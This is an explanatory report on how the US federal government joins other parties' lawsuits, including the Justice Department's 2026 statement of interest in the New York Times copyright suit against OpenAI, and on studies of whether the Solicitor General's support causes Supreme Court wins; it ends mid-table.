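# How federal government participation affects court outcomes in technology and AI cases

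## How can the federal government take part in a lawsuit between others?

The United States government regularly takes part in lawsuits in which it is neither plaintiff nor defendant. On 1 September 2026, for example, the Justice Department told a federal court in New York that training AI models on copyrighted text is lawful. The New York Times and other copyright owners had sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this was apparently the government's first brief in any of the many suits over AI training, and such a brief is only advisory and does not bind the judge.

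Still, the side the government backs usually wins, at least in the Supreme Court. To understand why, and to judge whether the same is true in technology cases, a reader needs to know which roles the government can take, who in the government decides to take them, and how the courts work.

### The courts

A federal lawsuit normally begins in one of 94 district courts, where a single judge, sometimes with a jury, hears the evidence and decides the case. The losing side can appeal to one of thirteen courts of appeals, most of which cover a group of states known as a circuit. A panel, usually of three judges, reviews the legal rulings and takes no new evidence. Most appeals must wait for a final judgment, but a party can immediately appeal an order granting or refusing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that keeps things as they are during the case. A court of appeals' ruling binds the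 district courts in its circuit, but a district judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

The Supreme Court sits above them, and its nine justices mostly choose their own cases. A party asks the Court to hear its case by filing a petition for certiorari (a cert petition), and the Court takes the case if four justices agree. They rarely do. In the term that began in October 2007, the Court received 8,241 cases and gave 75 of them full review, according to *We're Your Government and We're Here to Help* (Millett 2009), a guide for private lawyers by a former member of the Solicitor General's staff. The Court's readings of federal law bind every court in the country. Cases that start in state courts go through the state's own appeals process first, and the Supreme Court can then review them only on questions of federal law.

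The President nominates all of these federal judges and the Senate confirms them. Under the Constitution they hold office "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life or until they choose to leave. Congress can remove them only by impeachment and cannot cut their pay. States pick their own judges, many by election and for fixed terms.

### Four roles

The government can enter this system in four roles, which the table lists from the weakest to the strongest.

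| Role | Who in the government decides | Must the court give leave? | What the role allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amicus curiae (friend of the court) | The Solicitor General, in any appellate court | No | A written brief, and oral argument if the court agrees |
| Statement of interest | The Attorney General, or Justice Department officials acting for the Attorney General | No, on the government's reading of the statute | A written view, usually in a trial court |
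| Intervenor | The Solicitor General, for appeals and for the defence of an Act of Congress; otherwise other Justice Department officials | Yes, though some statutes oblige the court to grant it | Claims, evidence, settlement talks and appeals |
| Original party | The Justice Department, or an agency with its own power to sue | No | Full control of one side of the case |

An amicus curiae is someone who is not a party to a case but files a brief to advise the court. Companies, charities and professors often do this. In the federal courts of appeals, the United States and the states may file without asking anyone, while others need either the consent of all parties or the court's permission (Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29, as given in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

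The federal government has mostly lost that privilege in the Supreme Court, because since January 2023 no amicus has needed the parties' consent or the Court's permission to file (Supreme Court, 2022). Under Rule 37, any attorney admitted to practise there may file an amicus brief (Supreme Court, 2026). The government keeps some small advantages once the Court has taken a case, such as a limit of 9,000 words against 8,000 for a private amicus, and it need not disclose who paid for the brief. States, cities and Indian tribes get the same treatment.

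What an amicus cannot do matters more. It cannot bring a claim, put witnesses on the stand, appeal, or stop the parties from settling.

A statement of interest serves much the same purpose in a trial court but has a different legal basis. Under 28 U.S.C. § 517, *Interests of United States in pending suits*, the Attorney General may send the Solicitor General or any other Justice Department officer to attend to the interests of the United States in any federal or state lawsuit. In its OpenAI filing, reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the department quoted a 2017 Florida federal court ruling that the statute "contains no time limitation and does not require the Court's leave". The department has still asked for leave at least once, over the plaintiff's opposition, in *Continental Automotive Systems v. Avanci*, a 2020 patent-licensing case included among the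 antitrust filings in its *Statements of Interest*.

The law firm Weil describes statements of interest as a way for officials to argue for a legal interpretation without committing many staff or taking a position on who should win. The OpenAI filing was less neutral than that. The department took no side on whether ChatGPT's answers infringe copyright, but it asked the court to reject any argument that training does, which is a central issue in the case.

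Use of statements of interest has grown quickly. The Justice Department's list, which covers only antitrust matters, has two statements from 2009 to 2017, both about the proposed settlement of the Authors Guild's suit over Google's book scanning. It has eighteen from 2019, thirteen from 2025 and ten from 2026 as of 6 July. The cases often involve technology companies, and one statement from January 2025 concerns Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

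An intervenor joins an existing lawsuit as a party. In district courts, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 24 governs requests to intervene, which must be timely. The judge must let in anyone to whom a federal statute gives an unconditional right to intervene, and anyone with an interest that the case could damage and that the existing parties do not adequately represent. The judge may also let in someone whose claim or defence shares a question of law or fact with the case, or a government agency when a party relies on a statute or executive order that the agency administers.

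Two statutes give the United States a right to join certain lawsuits between others. If a private case calls the constitutionality of an Act of Congress into question, 28 U.S.C. § 2403(a) requires the court to notify the Attorney General and let the United States intervene. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Attorney General may join a suit over the denial of equal protection on grounds such as race or sex, after certifying that the case is of general public importance.

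Once the federal government joins a lawsuit as a party, it can file its own complaint, gather evidence, negotiate and appeal. If the original party on its side drops out, the government can continue alone only if it has a sufficient legal stake of its own.

Sources differ on who must approve an intervention. Millett writes that the Solicitor General must authorise every one, in any court. The official list of duties in the Justice Department's *Office of the Solicitor General* mentions only interventions to defend an Act of Congress, and the department's other descriptions add interventions in appellate courts. The difference matters when the government wants to join a trial-court challenge to a state law. That intervention would not defend an Act of Congress, so on the narrower reading other officials can approve it without the Solicitor General.

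In the last role, the government is the plaintiff or the defendant, as when it brings an antitrust case or a company challenges a federal order. It fully controls its own side, but it cannot appeal a loss without the Solicitor General's approval, except in cases handled by the few independent agencies that run their own litigation.

### The Solicitor General's office

The Solicitor General (SG) is the Justice Department official who decides what the United States argues in the Supreme Court, and the SG's office argues it. Congress created the post in 1870. The President appoints the SG, and the Senate confirms the appointment. Millett counted about twenty lawyers in the office in 2009, nearly all career civil servants who stay when administrations change.

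Those few lawyers appear in most of the cases that the Court decides on the merits, meaning on the legal question itself after full briefing. According to the Justice Department's *About the Office*, the United States takes part in about two-thirds of them. Millett's figures for individual Terms are somewhat higher, at 76% in 2006, 78% in 2007 and 69% in 2008. Much of this participation is voluntary. In the 2007 Term, the office filed thirty merits briefs as amicus and twenty-seven as a party.

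The federal government files amicus briefs for varied reasons, and the political scientist Pacelle warns in *The Solicitor General of the United States* against lumping them together. Some serve the President's agenda, such as the Biden administration's unsuccessful defense of the right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Others protect the routine business of federal agencies. In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), a state murder case, the Solicitor General's office filed a brief because the ruling would also affect federal criminal trials. The Court itself requests some briefs, which Pacelle regards as the closest to neutral advice.

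Millett, who worked in the SG's office from 1996 to 2007, wrote her account of how it reaches a position to help private lawyers win its support. The SG's lawyers first ask for the views of every affected agency and the relevant parts of the Justice Department, such as the Antitrust Division in an antitrust case. They also meet the private parties, who often send a memorandum of three to five pages beforehand. At these meetings the government's lawyers ask hard questions and do not reveal which way they are leaning.

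According to Millett, the office considers whether a ruling would disrupt a federal programme, contradict what the government has argued elsewhere, or affect national security or competition, and is not persuaded by appeals to sympathy for the client. It then settles on one position for the whole government.

The government's position often matches neither party's. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), a challenge to the city's handgun ban, the Solicitor General disagreed with the city and accepted that individuals have a right to bear arms. But he also urged the Court to apply a fairly lenient test to gun laws and send the case back to the lower courts.

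No comparable process seems to have preceded the OpenAI filing. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report from unnamed sources that it surprised both the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, neither of which would comment. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* lists the signers as an Associate Attorney General, an Assistant Attorney General and a senior counsel. This is a reason for caution in applying findings about the SG to statements of interest. When the SG signs a Supreme Court brief, the agencies have usually been consulted and career specialists have usually tested the argument, but a statement of interest doesn't guarantee either.

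The SG's office also has an advantage in getting time at oral argument. Each side in the Supreme Court normally gets half an hour and one lawyer. An amicus may speak only with the Court's permission, and if the party it supports objects, the Court will allow it "only in the most extraordinary circumstances". The SG's office routinely asks the party it supports for ten minutes of its time, or each side for five if it supports neither, and the justices commonly agree. Covert and Wang (2021) point out in *The Loudest Voice at the Supreme Court* that the justices almost never agree to such requests from anyone else.

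### When the Court asks

Sometimes the justices want the government's opinion before they decide whether to hear a case between others. They then issue a call for the views of the Solicitor General (CVSG), an order inviting the SG to file a brief. The practice dates from 1957. The Court now issues ten or eleven CVSGs a Term, according to Elwood's *No invitation necessary* (2026), though it issued twenty-five in the 2007 Term.

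Four Supreme Court justices must agree to invite the Solicitor General to file a brief. They usually do so because the case depends on a statute that a federal agency administers and the parties disagree about how much harm the lower court's ruling will cause. They also often invite a brief in cases that involve foreign relations.

The Court normally sets no deadline for the brief. The SG's office consults as described above, meeting with both sides, and by its own custom files in time for the Court's calendar, so it typically answers an autumn invitation by December. The brief recommends that the Court grant or deny review and gives the government's view of the legal question. Each party may reply in up to 3,000 words. The justices then vote on the petition as they would on any other.

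The SG can also file at this stage without an invitation, but the office long treated that as a last resort. Millett explains that the Court will ask if it wants help, and that an office that volunteered often would be overwhelmed with requests and lose credibility. Elwood found only eighteen such briefs in the 32 years from the start of the Clinton administration to the end of Biden's. The second Trump administration filed five in little more than its first year, on subjects including gun rights, religious liberty and climate suits against energy companies.

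### Persuading a judge and pressing one

Judicial independence is judges' freedom to decide on the law and the facts without pressure from the other branches or the parties. Life tenure and protected pay exist to secure it. None of the four roles threatens it in itself. A government lawyer who files a brief tries to persuade the judge with reasons, which the other side can answer and the judge can reject without penalty. An official pressures a judge by attaching a consequence to the ruling, such as by threatening impeachment or a smaller court budget, or by hinting that the government will not obey. Either persuasion or pressure could produce a high success rate, so the rate does not show which one occurred.

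Courts sometimes defer to the government, meaning they give its judgment extra weight because of who made it. That can be sensible, since an agency knows how its own programme works, but the judge is then relying on more than the argument itself.

Judges may also anticipate conflict with the elected branches when nobody has threatened it. Pacelle describes a "strategic" school of political science, which holds that justices sometimes vote against their own views to avoid antagonising those branches. He also cites research suggesting that the Court invites the SG to participate when it wants to know whether the government will support its decision. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school desegregation case. The Court cannot enforce its own judgments, and in *Brown* it would need the executive branch's help against states that were sure to resist.

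## How often does the side the Solicitor General backs win?

The simplest measure of the government's success is how often its side wins. *The Solicitor General Unbound* (Solimine, 2013) cites the standard figures from the *Supreme Court Compendium*, a statistical reference book. Since 1980, the United States has won between 53% and 88% of its Supreme Court cases as a party, and the side it supported as amicus has won between 53% and 85%. Solimine notes that these figures count every win, whether or not the government's brief contributed to it.

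Most counts define a win by what happened to the lower court's judgment. In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, Kearney and Merrill count a win for the petitioner, who lost in the lower court and asked the Court to review the case, if the Court sets that judgment aside. They count a loss if the Court affirms the judgment, dismisses the case or splits evenly, and a mixed result if it affirms one part and reverses another.

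This rule is easy to apply but crude. In *Wilson v. Seiter* (1991), the Court clarified a legal standard and sent the case back "out of an abundance of caution", although the lower court seemed likely to reach the same result again. This still counts as a win for the petitioner. A side can also win on grounds its supporters did not urge. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the Court to forbid police from questioning suspects in custody without a lawyer. The Court drew heavily on the ACLU's brief but required only that police give warnings first.

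### Advice on which cases to hear

At the cert stage, the SG succeeds if the Court follows the advice to take or refuse a case, regardless of who later wins. Elwood gives the example of *Trump v. Vance*, about a state criminal subpoena to a sitting president. The justices agreed to hear the case after the SG filed an uninvited brief, but later rejected the government's view of the law.

SCOTUSblog's *Final Stats OT09* (2010) counted 107 requests by the Supreme Court for the Solicitor General's views (CVSGs) in the five Terms from 2005 to 2009. Seven were still pending, and the Court followed the SG's advice in 86 of the other 100. The Court denied review in 84% of the 59 cases where the SG recommended denial, and granted it in 97% of the 33 cases where the SG recommended granting it. In the other eight, the SG suggested holding the petition for the time being, or vacating the lower court's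 decision and sending the case back without a full hearing. The Court agreed in half of those.

Because the Supreme Court takes only about 1% of petitions, advice to deny will often look successful even if it has no influence. Advice to grant is a harder test of influence, since even Paul Clement, a former Solicitor General and one of the most successful private lawyers at this stage, had a grant rate of only 21% on the petitions he filed between 2017 and 2020, according to Above the Law's *A Very Exclusive Club*.

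But 1% is too low a benchmark for these cases, because a petition that leads to a CVSG already interests at least four justices. Comparing the CVSG cases with each other is fairer. The Court heard 32 of the 33 that the SG recommended hearing, and at most 16% of those that the SG advised against hearing.

More recently, the Court has followed the SG's advice after a CVSG about 80% of the time, by Elwood's estimate. He found a lower rate for uninvited briefs, 16 of 22 resolved cases, or 73%. Four of those briefs concerned a stay, which is an order suspending a lower court's ruling during an appeal, and the Court followed the SG's advice in only one. In the other 18, which concerned which cases to hear, the Court followed the advice 15 times, or 83%, about as often as it follows invited advice.

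### As a party and as an amicus

Once the Court has taken a case, the government's results depend heavily on its role. SCOTUSblog calculated the percentage of cases that the government won as a party, and the percentage won by the side it supported as amicus:

| Term | Party: as petitioner | Party: as respondent | Party: overall | Amicus: for petitioner | Amicus: for respondent | Amicus: overall |
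|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 88% | 71% | 79% |
| 2006 | 75% | 64% | 70% | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| 2007 | 80% | 35% | 50% | 76% | 82% | 79% |
| 2008 | 73% | 28% | 45% | 84% | 60% | 76% |
| 2009 | 75% | 38% | 50% | 92% | 64% | 78% |

The government did better as an amicus than as a party in all five Terms, and the difference was greatest on the respondent's side. When the government was the respondent, defending a lower court's ruling, it won between 28% and 38% of the time in every Term but 2006. When it supported another respondent as an amicus, that party won at least 60% of the time.

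A separate count for the 2007 Term, in ABA Journal's *Solicitor General Had Winning Supreme Court Term*, gives nearly the same amicus rate. The SG was on the winning side in 20 of 25 amicus cases (80%), including six of seven business cases. With so few cases, one case changes the rate by four points.

Four of these five overall party rates are below the *Compendium*'s minimum of 53%, and the amicus rate for 2006 is above its maximum of 85%. The two sources must count cases or wins differently, so comparing a percentage from one with a percentage from the other would not reliably show a trend.

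The 2021 Term shows how the choice of cases can affect the win rate. *US Solicitor General Scored Well Overall Last Term* (Coyle 2022) reports that the SG's office took part in 52 of the 63 argued cases. It excludes two cases that the Court dismissed and one that ended in a 4–4 split, all of which Kearney and Merrill would have counted as losses for the petitioner. The government won 67% of the remaining 49. It won 58% as a party and 76% as an amicus, which works out to 14 wins in 24 cases and 19 in 25.

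The Solicitor General's office had a good success rate that Term but lost six of the eight biggest cases, including those on abortion and on carrying guns in public. A success rate counts *Dobbs*, the abortion case, the same as a technical dispute over a statute.

Comparable win rates for the 2024 and 2025 Terms are harder to find. *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025), SCOTUSblog's statistics for the 2024 Term, has no page on the SG's results. The Office of the Solicitor General's budget request, *FY 2027 Congressional Submission*, gives the number of the office's oral arguments (51 in the 2024 Term, and between 50 and 53 in each of the five before) but not how the cases ended.

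The government now takes part more often as a party, though. Vladeck calculated in *The Federal Government as a Party* that it was a party in 31 of the 62 cases on the 2024 Term's merits docket. Only the 2023 Term had previously reached half. Since the government wins less often as a party than as an amicus, this shift would lower its combined success rate even if its standing with the justices had not changed.

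### The base rate

A 75% success rate should be compared with how often petitioners and respondents usually win, rather than with 50%. SCOTUSblog estimates that petitioners win about 70% of Supreme Court cases and respondents about 30%. Truscott and Feldman count 44 reversals among the 59 federal appeals court rulings the Court reviewed in the 2024 Term, or 75%. The usual explanation is that the justices tend to take cases in which they suspect the lower court was wrong. Anyone who usually backs petitioners can therefore expect to win most of the time.

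Suppose that an SG with no influence at all backs the petitioner in 80 cases out of 100 and the respondent in the other 20. The SG's side would still be expected to win 62 of them:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

A 75% record would then be 13 points above expectation, not 25.

The 80–20 mix in the example is invented. Over the fifty years that Kearney and Merrill studied, the SG backed petitioners in 578 cases (66%) and respondents in 296 (34%). With that mix, an SG without influence would win about 56% of the time, so a 75% record would be about 19 points above expectation. The base rate still explains part of the SG's success, but less than in the example.

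The same calculation can make a mediocre record look better. In the 2009 Term the government won only 50% of its cases as a party. SCOTUSblog's percentages imply that it was the petitioner in only about a third of them, so its expected win rate was about 43%. As an amicus it backed petitioners and respondents about equally often, so its expected rate was 50%, and its side won 78%. Its advantage that Term was therefore about 7 points as a party and 28 as an amicus.

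These benchmarks are flawed because they include the cases in which the SG took part. If the SG's briefs help the side they support, the 70% and 30% already reflect some of that help.

### Fifty years of cases

In a 2000 study, law professors Kearney and Merrill avoided this problem by using cases without amicus briefs as their benchmark. Their data cover 6,141 cases argued before the Court in the 1946 through 1995 Terms. For each case they recorded the outcome, the number of amicus briefs on each side, and whether the SG, the ACLU, a state or the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had filed one.

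The two professors used the Court's official reports to identify which side each brief supported. The reports list a brief as supporting a party only if its conclusion asks for a particular result, and about 17% of briefs did not meet that test. To see whether leaving these briefs out would skew the results, the professors read 256 of them from randomly chosen cases. All but 16 supported one side, 127 the petitioner and 113 the respondent. Because the split was fairly even, leaving them out probably matters little.

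In the 2,752 cases without an amicus brief, petitioners won 60% of the time, respondents won 37%, and 3% of results were mixed. Kearney and Merrill compared that 60% with the petitioner's win rate in cases where a particular amicus took part. A helpful brief should raise the rate if it supports the petitioner and lower it if it supports the respondent.

| Amicus | Supporting the petitioner | Supporting the respondent |
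|---|---|---|
| Solicitor General | up 17 points (578 cases) | down 26 points (296 cases) |
| ACLU | up 6 points (250 cases) | down 1 point (251 cases) |
| AFL-CIO | up 3 points (120 cases) | down 14 points (121 cases) |
| States | up 5 points (320 cases) | down 9 points (358 cases) |
| All amicus briefs | up less than 1 point (5,117 briefs) | down 7 points (5,052 briefs) |

The SG had the largest effect, whether supporting petitioners or respondents. Petitioners won about 76% of the time with the SG's support and about 34% when the SG supported their opponent. SG support for petitioners was associated with a gain of at least 12 points in each of the five decades, while the figures for the ACLU and the AFL-CIO rose and fell and were sometimes negative.

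The SG's side won roughly 72% of these cases, compared with the 52% or so that the benchmark would predict. Kearney and Merrill summarise earlier studies that found similar raw rates of 77% for 1920 to 1966, about 75% for 1952 to 1982 and 72% for 1959 to 1986. *The Solicitor General's Mixed Record of Success* (Samuelson, 2024) also gives an average of 75%, with more than 90% in patent cases.

The side the SG backs wins more often when it is the petitioner, but the SG's support raises the win rate further above the benchmark when it is the respondent. Most other amici also helped respondents more. Kearney and Merrill suggest that this is because a petitioner usually needs a skilled lawyer to get the Court to take the case, while a respondent may be represented by the lawyer who won below and has never argued before the Court, and so gains more from a good outside brief.

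The two professors also asked whether the number of briefs matters. Petitioners with one supporting brief and none against them beat the benchmark by about 7 points, and those with two beat it by about 11, but three or more brought no gain. The SG accounted for much of this. When the professors excluded cases in which the SG filed as amicus, the gain shrank to less than 1 point for one brief and about 4 points for two.

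When they also removed the cases in which the government was a party, the gains returned, at about 6 points for one brief and 19 for two, though the second figure rests on only 61 cases. They think the SG's success as a litigant had hidden the smaller effect of other people's briefs. But that effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted separately for each of the four regular filers.

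To separate these influences, Kearney and Merrill used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The SG's support as amicus roughly doubled a petitioner's odds of winning, and the SG's opposition cut them by nearly half. Starting from the 60% benchmark, doubling the odds raises the petitioner's win rate to 75%, and halving them lowers it to about 43%. The petitioner's win rate in the raw counts was 34% when the SG opposed, so the estimated effect of the SG's support for respondents is smaller in the regression than in the simple comparison.

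No regular filer other than the Solicitor General had a significant effect both when supporting petitioners and when supporting respondents. ACLU briefs for petitioners raised petitioners' odds of winning by about 70%. Briefs for respondents lowered those odds by about 40% when the AFL-CIO filed them and about 35% when states did.

A related model gave much the same result for the government as a party. The government's odds of winning doubled when it was the petitioner, and its opponent's odds fell by about half when the government was the respondent. SCOTUSblog's figures for 2005 to 2009 show a smaller advantage, with the government winning about 75% of its cases as a petitioner against a base rate of 70%.

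The benchmark, cases with no amicus brief, is the weakest part of the study. In the study's last decade, 1986 to 1995, there were only 172 such cases, about 15% of those the Court heard. Cases that interest only the parties are unlikely to resemble those in which the Solicitor General chooses to file, and the differences could affect who wins. The regression does not solve this problem because it accounts for who filed briefs but not for the subject of the case or the strength of the arguments. Later researchers turned to matching for this reason.

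## Does the government's support cause those wins?

The Solicitor General's support causes a win only if the supported side would otherwise have lost. Nobody can observe that, because the Court decides each case once, either with the Solicitor General's brief or without it. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened in the other situation, and most of their disagreements are about how to make that estimate.

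### Four explanations

Four explanations of the SG's record are common. They are compatible, and each could account for part of it.

The SG may pick cases it is already likely to win, which would create a selection effect. Pacelle notes that the office reviews thousands of government losses in the lower courts and takes only the most promising to the Supreme Court. It has also become more selective. According to Cordray and Cordray, by 2010 it was asking the Court to hear only about fifteen cases a Term, down from about fifty. The SG has even more freedom as an amicus, because the government can stay out of a case altogether.

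The SG may have better lawyers. *The Success of Former Solicitors General in Private Practice* (Black and Owens, 2016) reports that 133 lawyers argued for the office between the 1979 and 2014 Terms, averaging about thirteen cases each, and that 69 of them had previously clerked for a justice. Justice Harry Blackmun privately graded the lawyers who argued before him, and three political scientists later found that the side with the better grade was more likely to win, even after they accounted for Blackmun's political leanings. If better lawyers explain the SG's record, the effect is real but has little to do with the government, and a company could get the same benefit by hiring equally good lawyers.

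The SG may share the politics of most of the justices, and would then win often without persuading any of them. *Locating U.S. Solicitors General in the Supreme Court's Policy Space* places the SGs of the Eisenhower through Obama administrations on the same left–right scale as the justices. An SG's position on it depends strongly on the appointing President's politics, and there is mixed evidence that SGs also move towards the Court's middle justice.

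Finally, the SG may change votes, because some justices may give the government's view more weight than they would give the same argument from anyone else. This is the only explanation in which the government's support causes the win.

### Two invented Solicitors General

A Solicitor General who picks likely winners can have the same record as one who changes votes. Suppose two Solicitors General each back one side in 40 cases. The first predicts the Court's votes very well but has no effect on them. The second chooses sides on policy grounds and ignores the odds, so only half of those sides would have won anyway, but that Solicitor General's briefs turn ten of the twenty expected losses into wins. Both could finish with 30 wins.

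| | Predictor | Persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the SG backs a side | 40 | 40 |
| Backed sides that would have won without the SG | 30 | 20 |
| Losses that the SG's brief turns into wins | 0 | 10 |
| Recorded wins | 30 | 30 |
| Success rate | 75% | 75% |

A researcher who sees only the wins cannot tell these two apart, because they differ in the second and third rows, which nobody can observe.

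Controlling for the features of each case helps only if the researcher's data include the features the Predictor uses to choose sides. Suppose the Predictor only backs sides that persuaded at least one judge in the court below. A researcher who compares only sides with such a dissent in their favour will find that they win 75% of the time whether or not the Predictor backs them, and will correctly conclude that it has no influence. But if the Predictor identifies strong cases by reading the trial record, and the researcher has no data on the record, the same comparison will wrongly attribute 25 percentage points of the win rate to the Predictor's influence.

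### Regression and the experienced lawyer

Early studies mostly used regression to separate the explanations, as Kearney and Merrill did when they estimated that the SG's support doubles a petitioner's odds. These regressions did not account for who the lawyers were. McGuire (1998), in *Explaining executive success in the U.S. Supreme Court*, controlled for each lawyer's experience before the Court and found that the SG's lawyers were no more likely to win than other experienced lawyers. Nelson and Epstein (2022), in *Human Capital in Court*, summarize his result as showing that an experienced opposing lawyer cancels out the government's advantage. If McGuire is right, the government's apparent special standing comes mostly from its lawyers' experience, and private clients can hire experienced lawyers too.

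Regression is less reliable here than usual because the SG's lawyers are so unlike most of the lawyers they face. Black and Owens give the example of a lawyer who has argued ten cases, appears for the petitioner and faces a fairly sympathetic Court, against an opponent who has argued once, appears for the respondent and faces an unsympathetic Court. If the more experienced lawyer wins, any of the three advantages could be the reason. Regression estimates how much each one adds, but few private lawyers have anything like the experience of the SG's staff. The estimate therefore depends on extending a trend into a range where there is little data, and a different assumption about the trend's shape can change the result.

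Nelson and Epstein make this criticism of older work on lawyers' experience in general. They add that some of those studies controlled for facts that were determined only by the decision, such as whether the Court struck down a law. Controlling for a consequence of a decision can distort an estimate of what caused it.

Segal and Reedy (1988), in *The Supreme Court and Sex Discrimination*, instead included the facts of each dispute in their model of the Court's decisions, which accounts more directly for the strength of a case. This approach works best in a narrow field such as sex discrimination, where the same kinds of fact recur, and would be hard to extend to everything the Court hears.

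### Comparing cert votes with predictions

The political scientists Ryan Black and Ryan Owens have done the most to test whether the SG changes votes. They began with the stage at which the justices choose their cases. *NOW v. Scheidler* concerned whether federal racketeering law applied to abortion protesters. Only three justices had clearly voted to hear the case, one short of the four needed, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was initially inclined to refuse. She switched after the SG filed a brief recommending review. In 1994 the Court ruled unanimously that the law applied.

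O'Connor may have had other reasons for switching her vote, so her switch alone is weak evidence. In *Solicitor General Influence and Agenda Setting on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Black and Owens (2011) used earlier research on what drives cert votes to estimate how each justice would have voted without the SG's advice. They compared these estimates with the actual votes recorded in the justices' archived papers. They relied mainly on cases in which the Court had invited the SG's brief, because the SG cannot choose those cases based on their prospects.

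Justices whose predicted view was completely opposed to the Solicitor General's recommendation still followed it 35% of the time. But justices of every political persuasion, including the Solicitor General's natural allies, were significantly less likely to follow advice that went against the weight of the law.

The 35% is better read as an upper limit on how often the SG changes a fully opposed justice's vote than as an estimate, although Black and Owens call the figure powerful evidence of influence. No model predicts votes perfectly, so some justices whom they predicted to disagree with the SG would have voted the SG's way without any brief. If their predictions were wrong one time in five, that alone would produce 20 of the 35 percentage points.

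Black and Owens developed this work in *Solicitor General Influence and Agenda Setting* (2012), a chapter of their book *The Solicitor General and the United States Supreme Court*. According to *Testing the Court*, Scherer's 2015 review of the book, they found there that the SG's office did best with briefs the Court had requested. Black and Owens take this as evidence against selection. The office freely chooses its cases only when it files uninvited briefs, so those briefs should do better than the requested ones if it succeeded mainly by choosing its cases.

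Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on a difference between invited and uninvited briefs. Elwood's more recent count found almost no difference, though it included too few uninvited briefs to settle the matter. Even in an invited brief, the SG chooses what to recommend, so a good Predictor could match that recommendation to the Court's likely decision.

### How matching works

Black and Owens used matching to study who wins after the Court has taken a case. Matching first discards the lawyers, whether from the SG's office or outside it, who have no good counterpart in the other group, instead of using a formula to adjust for the differences between the groups.

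Ideally, every SG lawyer would have an exact twin. The counterpart of a lawyer from the office who had argued ten cases, and was now arguing for a petitioner, would be an outside lawyer who had also argued exactly ten and was also arguing for a petitioner. Such twins are rare once the list of features grows. Black and Owens therefore used a looser version called coarsened exact matching, which Blackwell, Iacus and colleagues (2010), in *CEM*, describe in steps:

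1. Sort each feature into broad bands. Education, for example, becomes grade school, high school, college or graduate school.
2. Put together all the cases that fall into the same band on every feature.
3. Discard any group that doesn't contain both kinds of case, here an SG lawyer and an outside lawyer.
4. Return to the original, precise values for the cases that remain, and compare the outcomes.

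Wide bands keep more cases but allow worse matches. Black and Owens think this does little harm when matching on lawyers' experience. A lawyer who has never argued in the Court is at a clear disadvantage against one who has, but they doubt it mattered much that Paul Clement had argued over forty cases and Donald Verrilli, another Solicitor General, about thirty. They did not loosen the match on whether the lawyer represented the petitioner or the respondent, because the Court favours petitioners so strongly.

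Black and Owens's 2016 article covers all 3,336 cases argued between the 1979 and 2014 Terms, with 7,993 appearances by about 4,345 lawyers. It counts each appearance as a win or a loss. The table lists the features Black and Owens matched on.

| Feature | Measure |
|---|---|
| Experience | Earlier Supreme Court arguments by the lawyer and by any amicus lawyer on the same side |
| Opposing experience | The same count for the other side |
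| Resources | The gap between the two sides on a ten-step scale, from poor individuals (1) to the federal government (10) |
| Outside support | The number of amicus briefs |
| Side | Petitioner or respondent |
| Politics | Whether the lawyer argued for a liberal or conservative result, and how far the Court's middle justice leaned that way |
| Strength of the case | Whether a lower-court judge dissented, and whether lower courts had disagreed on the question |

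Matching cut the gap between SG lawyers and outside lawyers from 0.51 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 means the groups have the same mix of features and 1 means they don't overlap at all. Black and Owens then ran a regression on the matched cases to adjust for the small differences that remained.

They estimate that if an outside lawyer has a 50% chance of winning, an otherwise similar lawyer from the SG's office has about a 70% chance. Their book had reached the same conclusion with data up to the 2007 Term. Another of its chapters, *Solicitor General Influence and Briefs* (Black and Owens 2012), reports that the office's lawyers were more likely to win than lawyers with equal experience and other relevant similarities.

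This contradicts McGuire. The matching probably isn't the reason, because an ordinary regression on all of Black and Owens's data, without matching, gave an estimate close to the matched one. The studies more likely disagree because they cover different years or measured experience differently.

Each observation behind the 20-point estimate is a lawyer at oral argument, so the estimate covers both cases in which the government was a party and cases in which it was an amicus. In the amicus cases, the SG's support brings a brief, a skilled advocate and extra argument time, and the estimate does not separate their effects.

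The resource scale is also a weak basis for comparison. Black and Owens matched cases on the gap between the two sides' scores, so a federal case against an ordinary business (10 minus 6) can match a corporation's case against an individual (7 minus 3), though the disputes may have nothing else in common. They tried matching on who the parties were, but that left too few cases.

### The Court's wording

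The SG may also influence the wording of the Court's opinions, which can matter as much as the result because lower courts have to follow an opinion's reasoning. The political scientist Pamela Corley used plagiarism-detection software to compare briefs with opinions, and found that justices borrow more language from the SG's briefs than from others. She also found more borrowing from the briefs of experienced lawyers and elite Washington lawyers, so better lawyering could explain part of the extra borrowing from the SG.

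According to Scherer, Black and Owens found in their book that language and legal arguments were more likely to appear in the Court's opinion if they came from the SG's office. Even when the office lost, the Court was more likely to adopt its language than the language of a winning party with other lawyers.

This last result is the hardest to explain by the SG choosing sides that were already likely to win. Skill at predicting outcomes wouldn't make opinions share wording with the SG's brief in cases where the SG predicted wrongly. But shared wording doesn't show that the SG changed anyone's vote. A justice who rejects the SG's conclusion may still use its brief for the fullest account of a statute's history, for example. Some overlap is also unavoidable when a brief and an opinion discuss the same statute and precedents.

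### Lawyers who leave the office

Many of the SG's lawyers later move to private firms, where they argue before the same justices. If the advantage comes from their skill or their knowledge of the Court, they should keep it after they move. Clients seem to believe they do, since former SG Paul Clement charged $1,350 an hour in 2015. There are also enough of these lawyers to study, since they took part in roughly 10% of argued cases in the 1980s and in 40% to 50% in most Terms since the early 2000s.

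Black and Owens made three comparisons in their 2016 article, each with its own matched set of cases:

| Comparison | Estimated difference in the chance of winning |
|---|---|
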